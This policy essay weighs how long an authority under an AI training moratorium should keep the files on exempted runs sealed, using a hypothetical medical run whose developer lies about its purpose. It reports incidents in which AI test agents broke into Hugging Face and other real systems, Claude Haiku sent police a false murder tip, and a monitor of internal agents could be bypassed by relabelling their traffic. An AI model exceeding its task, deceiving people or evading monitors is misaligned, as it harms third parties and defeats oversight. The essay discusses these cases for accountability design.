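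Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. The wait would be almost useless for outside scrutiny because it would end in the middle of month 4, before most outsiders could have formed an opinion about the model.

Forecasts of the effects of such waits give a rough idea of how much a few months of internal use matter. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers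 keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates aren't independent, since both come from models built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every improved model, so two or three months of illicit use of a single model should matter less. But under a moratorium, the developer's older models might be much worse than the new one, because the law would have stopped it from training anything in between. The illicit model would then speed up the developer's research more than the forecasts suggest.

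Regular reports on internal use could help outsiders notice that a developer lied in its application. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers report test scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, including scores on RE-Bench, which tests skill at AI research. It would also let developers disclose which public models an internal model is related to, first to auditors and regulators and, after a short delay, to the public. If the medical developer reported every 90 days from the start of internal use, its first report would come in month 8. A high RE-Bench score would be hard to explain for a diagnostic model, although a developer that lied in its application might also leave the test out.

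### How long other governments need

Some abuses would be favours that the United States and China had both allowed. Other member states could then do little except threaten to leave the treaty. How fast they could leave depends on the treaty's notice period, which is the time between announcing a withdrawal and being free of the treaty's limits.

Finke recommends a notice period of four months. He considers a country outside the treaty that was far behind but has just bought enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data center for them. The members need to be free of the limit before that country can overtake them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale center takes 12 months, but one company finished a frontier facility in about four, so Finke uses the shorter figure. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in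 a study of 86 international agreements.

A government that learned of the false medical run in month 2 and gave notice immediately would be free in month 6, a month before the model's release. If it learned in month 18, it would be free in month 22, when the developer would already have been using the model for 17 months.

Finke was considering an outside country that catches up, so the figure is only a rough guide to how fast a member could respond to cheating. The construction times are also for huge facilities, whereas copying the medical run would take fewer than 400 chips, which many governments could fit in an existing building. Finke acknowledges that construction could take less time if the treaty restricted smaller data centers. For small runs, then, law and diplomacy would cause most of the delay in a government's response.

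### Two incidents from the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack escalated on 11 July and ended on 13 July. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, and on 29 July it agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended and four weeks after the agreement.

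METR had unusually good access. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, mostly to have AI systems help read this material. They still had to go back twice because the data they first received was incomplete. Their report does not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, while narrower ones could give the public basic facts sooner.

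Investigators of the medical run would also need time. If they took four weeks and received the whole file in month 2, they would report in month 3, with one month of training left. If they received it in month 3, they would report just as training ended. The dates in the table therefore have to be when somebody has understood the file, and publication must come several weeks earlier.

Evidence can also disappear quickly. METR could not question the main model involved in the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. In the medical case, the finished model would be the best proof that the developer had lied about its purpose. A rule that relies on late scrutiny should require the developer to keep a copy of the model.

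OpenAI's short early announcement was useful well before METR had finished. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the company responded by searching its own test records. Within nine days, by 30 July, it had found and announced three cases in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. The company found it seven months later, in August, while collecting transcripts for METR.

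The other incident took longer to come out. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Two days after telling the police, Anthropic told the public in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes the practical impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair in the Philadelphia case, because the tip went to spam and no homicide investigator saw it.

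The police heard about the tip after 81 days, but Anthropic itself noticed only after 72, so a stricter publication rule would have saved nine days at most. If the medical developer's staff began misusing their model at the start of month 5 and the misuse also took 81 days to come out, the news would arrive late in month 7, after the public release.

A lie would probably take longer to come out than either of these incidents did. The companies were reporting accidents and came forward themselves. The medical developer would be trying to hide what it had done, and would be unlikely to invite METR to read its transcripts.

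### The case for publishing at once

In July 2026, AI 2040 described how its preferred policy of immediate publication would work. Code, prompts and the models' written reasoning would go into a database that anyone could query, for example by asking an AI to write a report on what a company was doing. The finished models and some of the training data would stay secret. To stop anyone from smuggling out a model, the database could send out only about one megabyte per second, and everything it sent would be public.

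The forecasters' best argument is that public disclosure makes cheating harder. A developer that wants to push the boundaries of the rules can study a small team of overworked government auditors and learn what they check, but it can't predict what thousands of strangers will look for, including engineers at rival companies who are eager to catch it. The forecasters mention runs that a developer claims are allowed but that are arguably illegal, and the medical run fits that description. If its data were public in month 1, a rival's engineer might see within days that it was mostly computer code.

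They also worry about where officials get their advice. If the details are secret, the only experts who know the latest research work for the companies that the officials are supposed to regulate. Letting rival companies inspect each other's work would help, but they would all still share an interest in weak rules. Publication would let academics and other independent experts contribute. It would also help courts decide whether an authority had treated a company unfairly, for example if a rejected applicant claimed that the medical developer had received a favour.

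A METR evaluator's account on the blog Planned Obsolescence gives some support from experience. For months while METR was preparing a report on risks at AI companies, only a tiny group there could discuss everything the companies had told them. When a wider range of colleagues could join in, they raised many new points. The evaluator also had to ask companies narrow questions whose relevance to risk the companies could see. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the staff whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

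The argument about cheating applies fully to exempted runs. If only a run's name, purpose and size are published at the start, outsiders probably could not detect a well-prepared lie. The argument about advice is weaker under a moratorium. The AI 2040 plan lets frontier research continue, so officials would constantly have to judge new techniques, whereas an authority that grants a few dozen exemptions a year has fewer decisions to make and could consult independent scientists about each one.

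A moratorium's supporters might also be less willing than the forecasters to let methods leak to covert projects, since the moratorium depends on keeping those projects weak. The forecasters also warn that companies might avoid safety tests whose results could embarrass them. This would be especially harmful when the exemptions are meant for safety testing. The METR evaluator calls full transparency "a very tall order" because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

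### Can late exposure still deter?

If immediate publication would do too much harm, a delayed release might still prevent abuse by making exposure certain. Delaying a penalty by a year or two reduces its deterrent value fairly little. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a company would value a $100 million fine due in 18 months at about $87 million today, and the same fine due in 25 years at about $9 million.

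The chance of being fined matters more than the delay. Suppose the lie about the medical run is worth $50 million to the developer. If the file never comes out and there is a one-in-three chance that a whistleblower promptly exposes the lie, a $100 million fine has an expected cost of $33 million, so lying pays. If the file always comes out in month 18 and the developer then has an 80% chance of being fined, the expected cost is about $69 million after discounting for the delay. Lying then pays only if the chance of a fine falls below about 58%. The case for late exposure therefore depends on whether the developer is still likely to be fined after the wait.

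By month 18, some of the people who wrote a false application may have left the company, perhaps with a bonus for the model's success. The company can still pay a fine unless it has closed or has no money, but the people who decided to lie have less to fear once they have left. A named person should therefore sign the application and stay liable for it after leaving. An official who granted an exemption as a favour and has since taken a job with the developer should also stay liable.

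A longer disclosure delay is more likely to span a change of government. American presidential terms last 48 months, so an eighteen-month delay that starts on a random date has a three-in-eight chance of including an inauguration, compared with one in sixteen for a three-month delay. A new government can help scrutiny because it may be eager to expose its predecessor's favours. But officials near the end of a term could grant favours knowing that the files would come out after they had left, and a friendly successor might drop the case.

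The treaty might not last either. With four months' notice, a government could announce its withdrawal in month 13 and be out by month 17, just before the medical file appeared. The treaty would have to say that penalties for earlier conduct still apply after a government withdraws. Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Publishing the file would damage a government's reputation even if no court could fine it.

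**Limitation periods.** US federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil fine. The Supreme Court ruled in Gabelli v. SEC (2013) that in fraud cases the five years start when the fraud occurs, even if the agency doesn't know about it. If that rule applied to the medical developer, the period would end around month 60. An eighteen-month disclosure delay would leave the agency about three and a half years to act. With a ten-year delay, like the one for American chemical secrets, the period would end before the file became public. A moratorium law could avoid this problem by starting the limitation period when the file becomes public.

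Private lawsuits could add to the penalty. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness. Holding an exemption should not protect it either. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own. A developer that secretly used its medical model for AI research might not have injured anyone who could sue, so the authority would still need its own power to impose fines.

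**Some harm can't be reversed.** A fine in month 18 can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or remove what the developer learned from using it. The METR evaluator notes that if AI progress became steep enough, a small lead could quickly turn into an overwhelming advantage. A developer that expected to be, by month 18, too powerful for any court to punish would have little reason to worry about the file.

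At its stated size, the medical run would use about as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, and the leading models have moved well beyond that one since 2025. A developer that lied about the run could make money from the lie but probably couldn't escape the law, so the threat of a large fine in month 18 should still be a deterrent. For an exemption a hundred times larger, a fine might come too late to matter, and somebody outside the developer would have to catch the lie before the staff started using the model.

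## How long should the delay be?

The best delay depends on how much harm immediate publication would do, how valuable immediate scrutiny would be, and how quickly each fades. A short formula shows how these four quantities work together. Nobody has measured any of them for an exempted run, so the formula is only an illustration, but it helps show which disagreements matter.

### A formula for one piece of information

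Suppose that publishing a piece of information on the day of the grant would do harm S, because a rival or a covert project could use it. If the harm fades at a constant rate a, publication after T months does harm of S e^(-aT), where e is about 2.718. Public scrutiny on the day of the grant would be worth V. Its value fades at rate b, so a wait of T months loses V(1 - e^(-bT)). The total cost of the delay is the sum of the two:

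L(T) = S e^(-aT) + V(1 - e^(-bT))

Immediate publication costs S, and permanent secrecy costs V. In between, each extra month reduces the harm by roughly aS e^(-aT) and the value of scrutiny by roughly bV e^(-bT). Waiting makes sense while the harm is falling by more than the value of scrutiny. Setting the two amounts equal gives the best delay:

T = ln(aS/(bV)) / (a - b)

This calculation works only if the secret loses value faster than scrutiny does (a > b). If the secret loses value more slowly, the calculation gives the worst delay instead of the best. It also requires aS to be greater than bV. Otherwise, waiting loses more than it saves from the first day, and the authority should publish at once.

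Half-lives are easier to picture than rates. A half-life is the time a quantity takes to fall by half, which equals 0.693 divided by the rate. New America's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015) uses the term for how long intelligence agencies can keep something hidden. Here it means how long a secret stays harmful, whether or not anyone has discovered it.

If the half-life is 6 months for the secret and 12 months for scrutiny, a is 0.116 and b is 0.058. The table shows the total cost of different delays with these values and V = 100.

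| Delay | S = 50 | S = 100 | S = 141 | S = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **50** | 100 | 141 | 200 |
| 3 months | 51 | 87 | 116 | 157 |
| 6 months | 54 | 79 | 100 | 129 |
| 12 months | 63 | **75** | 85 | 100 |
| 18 months | 71 | 77 | **82** | 90 |
| 24 months | 78 | 81 | 84 | **88** |
| Never published | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The lowest cost in each column is in bold. If S is half of V, the authority should publish at once. The best delay is 12 months if S equals V, 18 months if S is 1.41 times V, and 24 months if S is twice V.

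Anyone who likes the eighteen-month patent rule could therefore defend it by choosing a suitable S, so the formula can't prove which delay is best. It is more useful for showing that the exact delay matters little once S and V are settled. When S and V are equal, every delay from 6 to 24 months gives a total loss between 75 and 81. Negotiators choosing between 12 and 18 months would change that loss by only two points, while a mistake about S could increase it by far more.

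Confidential review lengthens the best delay because it reduces what publication adds. If interim reviewers read the sealed record from the first day and provide half the value of public scrutiny, V falls from 100 to 50, and with S at 100 the best delay rises from 12 months to 24. But most of the benefit comes from the review itself, which cuts the loss under a 12-month delay from 75 to 50. Extending the delay to 24 months only reduces the loss to 44.

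If the reviewers turn out to be useless, a 24-month delay produces a loss of 81, compared with 75 for a 12-month delay. That difference of 6 is about as large as the longer delay's benefit when review works. An authority that thinks the two outcomes are equally likely should wait about 17 months.

### When a middle delay is the worst choice

If the half-lives are swapped, the harm from disclosure halves every 12 months and the value of scrutiny halves every six. With S and V both at 100, the total loss is 100 if the authority publishes at once or never publishes. It is 125 if the authority publishes after 12 months, because half the harm remains and scrutiny has lost three-quarters of its value. With these half-lives, the authority should publish at once if S is smaller than V and never if S is larger.

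A moratorium could push algorithmic insights into this all-or-nothing case. Suppose the harm from publishing an insight halved every eight months, in line with the recent threefold yearly progress in algorithms, and scrutiny kept its 12-month half-life. If S equaled V, the best delay would be 14 months. But if the moratorium slowed progress to less than two-thirds of that pace, as the full draft treaty probably would, the harm would take more than 12 months to halve, and no intermediate delay would be best.

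Commercial secrets seem better suited to a fixed delay. Epoch AI measured a four-month gap between open-weight and closed models. Using that gap as a rough substitute for a half-life gives a best delay of nine and a half months when S equals V.

The answer also becomes very unstable as the two half-lives approach each other. With half-lives of 6 and 12 months, doubling S adds one year to the best delay. With 8 and 12 months it adds two years, and with 11 and 12 months it adds eleven years. Nobody could estimate the half-lives well enough to tell these cases apart, so it would be unwise to rely on the formula when the half-lives are close.

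### Why one date for the whole file works badly

The file on an exempted run contains both kinds of secret. Suppose half of the potential harm comes from commercial details with a half-life of six months, and half from algorithmic insights with a half-life of two years. Suppose also that S and V each total 100 and that the value of scrutiny has a half-life of 12 months. The best single date for publishing the whole file is then about six months after the grant, with a total loss of 96. This is barely better than the loss of 100 from publishing everything immediately or never publishing.

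Splitting the file works much better. Outsiders checking for favouritism or lies mostly don't need the algorithmic insights, so suppose the rest of the file provides 90% of the value of scrutiny. The authority should then keep the insights sealed and publish the rest after just under two months, which reduces the total loss to about 60. If the rest provides only 70% of the value, the authority should publish it after about six months, and the total loss is about 76. These percentages are guesses, but the reduction is large enough that the parties to a moratorium should probably spend more time on dividing the file than on choosing the number of months.

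### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that all losses can be added up and traded against each other, which is doubtful when the harm is irreversible. An authority can't take a file back once it has published it, so it has a reason to wait if it expects to learn more about the danger. But an abusive run can also do permanent damage, and early scrutiny might be the only way to prevent it. Irreversibility therefore favours secrecy only when the published technique is more dangerous than the unsupervised run.

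The value of scrutiny also falls in steps. For the medical run, it drops when training ends, when internal use starts and again at release. Most of the value for restraining this particular model is gone by month 7, so the 12-month half-life is reasonable only for someone who cares a good deal about penalties and better rules.

Harm can also grow after publication, because a technique can help with every later model. If a covert project gets a technique a year early, it may still be further along than it otherwise would have been, even long after the technique becomes common knowledge. A single S that shrinks with time doesn't describe this well.

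People also disagree widely about S. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* predicts that the secrets of advanced AI will soon be the United States' most important defence secrets, deserving the same protection as blueprints for the B-21 bomber. Buck and Anders, in Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, doubt that AI companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models aren't far behind despite less computation and worse data. With half-lives of 6 and 12 months, someone who put S at half of V would publish at once, while someone who put it at eight times V would wait four years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it highly contested whether society gains or loses when broad improvements in AI spread. If society gains, S is negative and there is no reason to wait.

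V is no easier to agree on. A government that trusts its own inspectors will think public scrutiny adds little, while a rival company that did not get an exemption will think it adds a lot.

Leaks also reduce S. If 47% of S were lost immediately whatever the authority did, in line with the AI 2040 forecasters' guess for a guarded site, the 12-month answer would fall to one month.

### Delays that change behaviour

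The formula also assumes that the length of the delay doesn't affect what the developer does. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, drop that assumption for software flaws. In their mathematical model, a public body chooses a protected period during which it keeps a flaw secret, and the vendor chooses when to release a fix. Attacks hurt the vendor's customers more than they hurt the vendor, so the vendor tends to release the fix later than would be best for society. The public body can improve the outcome by shortening the protected period, which pushes the vendor to release the fix sooner.

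Arora and colleagues find that a longer period doesn't always produce a better fix. They also find that the public body can set a shorter period if some users can protect themselves with a workaround while they wait for the fix.

The comparison with exempted runs is loose, but a developer that expects early exposure may be less willing to lie, which would be a benefit of a short delay that the formula leaves out. But the developer might also write a vaguer file or rush its product out before the publication date. A complete file deposited before training would limit the vagueness. The rush is harder to prevent, which is a reason not to publish detailed commercial information just before a likely release.

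*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between software vendors, their users and a hacker, in which a vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update and each user decides whether the update is worth the trouble of installing. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. This makes sense because a hacker who would soon have found the flaw anyway learns little from the announcement.

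AI has made software flaws easier to rediscover. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts around 1,500 serious flaws that 21 notable organizations disclosed in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws by itself. A moratorium would instead make training methods harder to rediscover, because it would limit research. The shrinking disclosure deadlines in software security are therefore a poor guide to how soon an authority should publish algorithmic insights.

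### A schedule for the parts of the file

For most parts of the file, judging whether S is larger than V, and which fades faster, is easier than putting numbers on either. These comparisons are enough to set a rough schedule.

| Information | When to publish | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, purpose, planned FLOP, broad types of training data and reasons for the grant | At once | Outsiders need these facts most, and rivals gain little from them |
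| FLOP actually used, changes made during training and ordinary test results | After a lag: 30 days after release or 12 months after the grant, whichever is sooner | Most of the commercial harm ends once people can test the product |
| Detailed data sources, engineering details and code that uses only known techniques | After a lag: 12 months after the grant | The secrets probably fade faster than the value of scrutiny |
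| Test results that expose a danger | On a condition: most affected users have installed a fix | Early publication would help attackers |
| Algorithmic insights | On a condition: someone else has published them, or the authority has adjusted its limits | They may fade more slowly than the value of scrutiny |
| Model weights, patients' records and the security of a site in use | Never under the schedule | Publication could do serious harm at any date, and outsiders can judge the exemption without them |

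The immediate notice should include the broad types of data because they could expose a misdescribed run. A rival would learn very little from "mostly medical records" or "mostly computer code", but the medical developer would have to either reveal its real plan or tell a lie that inspectors could check against the data. The exact mixture is more valuable to competitors, so it can be disclosed later.

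The file should have a separate entry for changes made during training. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the CTB approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer reports any that it makes. A file with only the original plan might therefore describe a somewhat different run from the one that took place.

The Executive Council should approve lower FLOP limits before the authority publishes an algorithmic insight. The draft lets the Director-General change the limits immediately if inaction would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. If the authority lowered the limits on its own and published an insight the next day, China or the United States could still refuse to approve the change. The old limits would then return within a month, and covert projects would already have the technique.

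### Three, six, twelve or eighteen months for the medical run

The detailed commercial part of the medical run's file is the hardest to set a release date for. Publishing it three months after the exemption is granted seems like a bad tradeoff. Investigators would have little chance of understanding it before training ended, while rivals would have the details four months before the product went on sale. That is enough time for a rival with an exemption and enough chips to train a competing model.

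Six months is better. The file would come out a month before release, when the authority could still restrict the model or hold back the product. A rival that started copying then would need about three months to train its own version, so it couldn't get to market first. But this depends on the invented timeline, and a developer that planned to release in month 12 would lose much more.

With a 12-month lag, the developer would have had five months of sales before rivals saw the details. Outsiders could no longer prevent the release, but they could still ask for a fine, new limits on internal use or better rules. An 18-month lag would protect the developer for six more months, by the end of which competitors would have been able to study the product for almost a year. Meanwhile, the authority would keep granting exemptions under rules that might have a gap.

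Six to twelve months is therefore a sensible range for this part of the file. The schedule uses twelve months because developers' timelines vary and the immediate notice already gives outsiders an early start. Without that notice, the case for six months would be much stronger.

### When to start counting

A 12-month delay is only as reliable as the event that starts it. The table compares the ordinary medical run with a version in which the developer keeps adjusting the model until month 16 and uses it only internally.

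| Starting event | Ordinary run: month of publication | Stalling developer: month of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | 12 | 12 |
| End of training | 16 | 28 |
| Public release | 19 | Never |

Counting the delay from release is the weakest choice, because a developer can postpone disclosure forever by never releasing the model. American rules on medical devices allow a similar delay. Sponsors must register many clinical trials in a public database, but under the regulation, as published by FindLaw, the database's director withholds most of the registration details for a new type of device until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves or clears it.

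Many medical devices are never approved or cleared. *Regulatory approval of new medical devices* followed 218 devices that had appeared in published clinical studies and found that only 99 (45%) received approval or clearance. Of the 46 that academics had developed without a company, only five did. Most of these projects presumably failed for honest reasons, and the public could at least read the studies. But an AI developer could choose not to release a model because it was valuable inside the company, and models built for safety tests may never be meant for release.

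The end of training is a better starting event, but a developer could postpone it indefinitely because the draft treaty counts fine-tuning and other later adjustments as training. A rule could borrow from US federal regulations (eCFR), which define a clinical trial's completion date as the day researchers collect the last data on the main outcome from the final participant, even if the sponsor has ended the trial early. The equivalent for an AI run might be the day the developer gives the CTB the final model or abandons the run. This would cover cancelled runs, although the developer would still decide when to call a model final.

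Some submarine patent applicants used their control over a date in this way by filing continuations, which are follow-up applications based on an earlier one. Lemley and Moore report in *Ending Abuse of Patent Continuations* that continuations took 4.16 years on average to become patents, compared with 1.96 years for original US applications. The longer average includes honest delays as well as deliberate ones, and an outsider would have trouble telling them apart.

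American rules on clinical trial results can tie the due date to an event, but they also set a final deadline. According to the National Library of Medicine, results are normally due one year after the trial's completion date. A sponsor seeking approval for its product can certify this and wait longer. The results are then due 30 days after the earliest of several specified events, and no later than two years after the certification. Trials completed before 18 January 2017 predate this rule, and the library says sponsors owe no results for them if the FDA had not approved the product by the completion date.

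The schedule for ordinary test results works similarly. Release can bring publication forward, to month 8 for the medical run, but publication must happen by month 12 even without a release. The final deadline should run from the date of the grant, because the developer can't postpone it.

"Grant" still needs a definition. Under the draft, the CTB could authorize a carveout for medical technology as a whole. If the delay started then, the file on a run three years later would be overdue before training began. The delay should instead start when the inspectors approve the particular run in writing. If a carveout replaced that approval with a simpler procedure, the CTB would need to issue a dated permission for each run.

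Counting from the grant would force a developer that waited ten months for its chips to publish its detailed plans while it was still training. This would be unfair if the wait was somebody else's fault, but letting developers pause the count would recreate the problem with the other starting events. A simpler solution is for the approval to expire if training hasn't started within, say, three months. The developer could then reapply and get a new date. The public would lose very little, because the developer would not have trained anything under the old approval.

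## Who watches while the record is sealed, and what guarantees its release?

With a 12-month delay, the public would know the medical run's purpose and size from month 0 but not see the detailed file until month 12. Until then, only the people allowed to read the sealed record could compare the developer's claims with its code and data. The public would also need some assurance that the file would come out on time and unaltered.

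### Inspectors, governments, legislators and courts

Under the draft treaty, the inspectors and the governments of the United States and China could read the full record from the start. But the inspectors would have approved the run themselves, so exposing a lie would mean admitting that they had missed it. The two governments might overlook each other's favours, and neither they nor the inspectors would have to tell the public anything.

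Legislators would have less to hide and could raise the matter in public, but they would need a legal right to see the sealed record. In November 2026 a committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about a report by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had redacted parts of the report. Its head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the redacted information because it could help other AI developers, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026).

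Judges can read secret documents in private, as American judges sometimes do in freedom-of-information cases. But a court acts only when somebody sues, and Bloomberg's case against the Federal Reserve took more than two years. Courts are better suited to disputes about redactions and extensions than to catching a false application before training ends in month 4. People would at least know from the public notice in month 0 that there was a file to sue over.

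### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Independent evaluators have technical skills that most legislators and judges lack. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as training information, is commercially sensitive. An authority over exempted runs would have much the same problem.

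Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication of their conclusions.

An earlier pilot suggests that access to a company's systems reveals things that documents don't. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR evaluator spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The evaluator found that changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitors ignored it. Anthropic fixed another bug within a day of hearing about it. A reviewer of the medical run should similarly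 be able to inspect the training cluster as well as the file.

Reviewers who read a private file can also correct a misleading public summary. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speedup that AI gave its research at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public version would have had trouble making that objection.

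OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the four groups' reports and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own alignment tests.

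Some of the terms would make it much harder to expose an abusive exemption. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the rules, under which Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer on the medical run told a reviewer that the application was false, the developer could decline to confirm it. Under Apollo's terms, the reviewer could then report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions.

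Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses another restriction, which bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such a term would greatly benefit a developer that released a harmless medical model and kept a more general version for its own staff. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but for an exempted run, the full findings should go to somebody outside the developer.

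OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of review and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

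### What the reviewers could publish

Charnock, Williams and their co-authors set out four levels of public disclosure. For the medical run, they would work like this:

| What reviewers publish | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that a review took place |
| A statement that the review occurred | The developer's name and the purpose and dates of the review |
| A summary report | Also the scope, the reviewers' access, their main findings, the limits of their work and their recommendations |
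| A detailed report | Also the methods, the evidence and the reasoning |

The first two options make companies more willing to let reviewers in, but people could mistake a bare statement for a sign that all was well. An agreement for either kind of report could include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings, leaving the public with only the purpose and dates.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. On this timetable, the medical run would have a report in month 3, before training ends, and another in month 6, before the public release. An exit clause makes some sense while companies volunteer for these reviews. But a developer that wants an exemption from a moratorium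 is asking for a favour, so the authority could make publication a condition of the exemption.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the detailed report that the British committee asked about, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, had no important redactions apart from those it pointed out. The October report's subject, how fast a company's research is going, is probably more valuable to competitors.

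Much of the file on an exempted run would also be valuable to competitors, so a rule that allowed redaction of anything "commercially sensitive" could remove most of it. But reviewers of the medical run could answer some important questions, such as whether the training data was mostly medical, without revealing much.

### What confidential reviewers cannot replace

The number of reviewers limits how much they can check. METR's investigation at OpenAI in the summer took three people six days on site. Visits of that length to 30 exempted runs a year would take 540 person-days, or about two and a half full-time jobs, not counting the time to analyse the evidence and write the reports. If each run instead got a review the size of Apollo's, which took six people four months, the authority would need 60 full-time reviewers. There may not be enough qualified people who have no ties to the developers.

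Under the 2026 arrangements, the developer also has a say in who reviews it. For example, OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company can withdraw whatever authority it has given the evaluators. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties haven't stopped METR from publicly questioning Anthropic's conclusion about the early warning threshold. But Gyges is right that a company can end a voluntary arrangement, which is a good reason to write reviewers' access into the treaty and have someone other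 than the developer choose the reviewers.

Stronger arrangements have precedents. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Charnock et al. also suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job with a company they have evaluated. The drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator must learn the developer's systems.

Confidential review is also weaker on questions of judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone must rely on opaque judgement. Reviewers could reliably check what data the medical run used, but many more experts should be able to comment on whether an unusual safety experiment was worth its risk, and they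 can't do that until they see the evidence.

Every additional reader gives thieves another target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March, and that attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. Reviewers should therefore read the most sensitive parts of a file on the developer's premises instead of keeping copies.

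### How to prove that nobody rewrote the file

A developer or an official might try to edit the sealed record before its release to hide something. A cryptographic hash function makes such edits easy to detect. It turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest, and any change to the file changes the digest. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The full digest has 64 characters, and nobody can reconstruct a long file from it.

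For the medical run, the procedure could work as follows:

1. Before the grant, the developer divides the file into parts according to their release dates, adds some random characters to each part and gives everything to the authority.
2. The authority checks that nothing is missing and calculates the digest of each part.
3. On the day of the grant, the authority publishes the digests in its notice. Libraries and other governments save copies, so the authority can't quietly replace the digests later.
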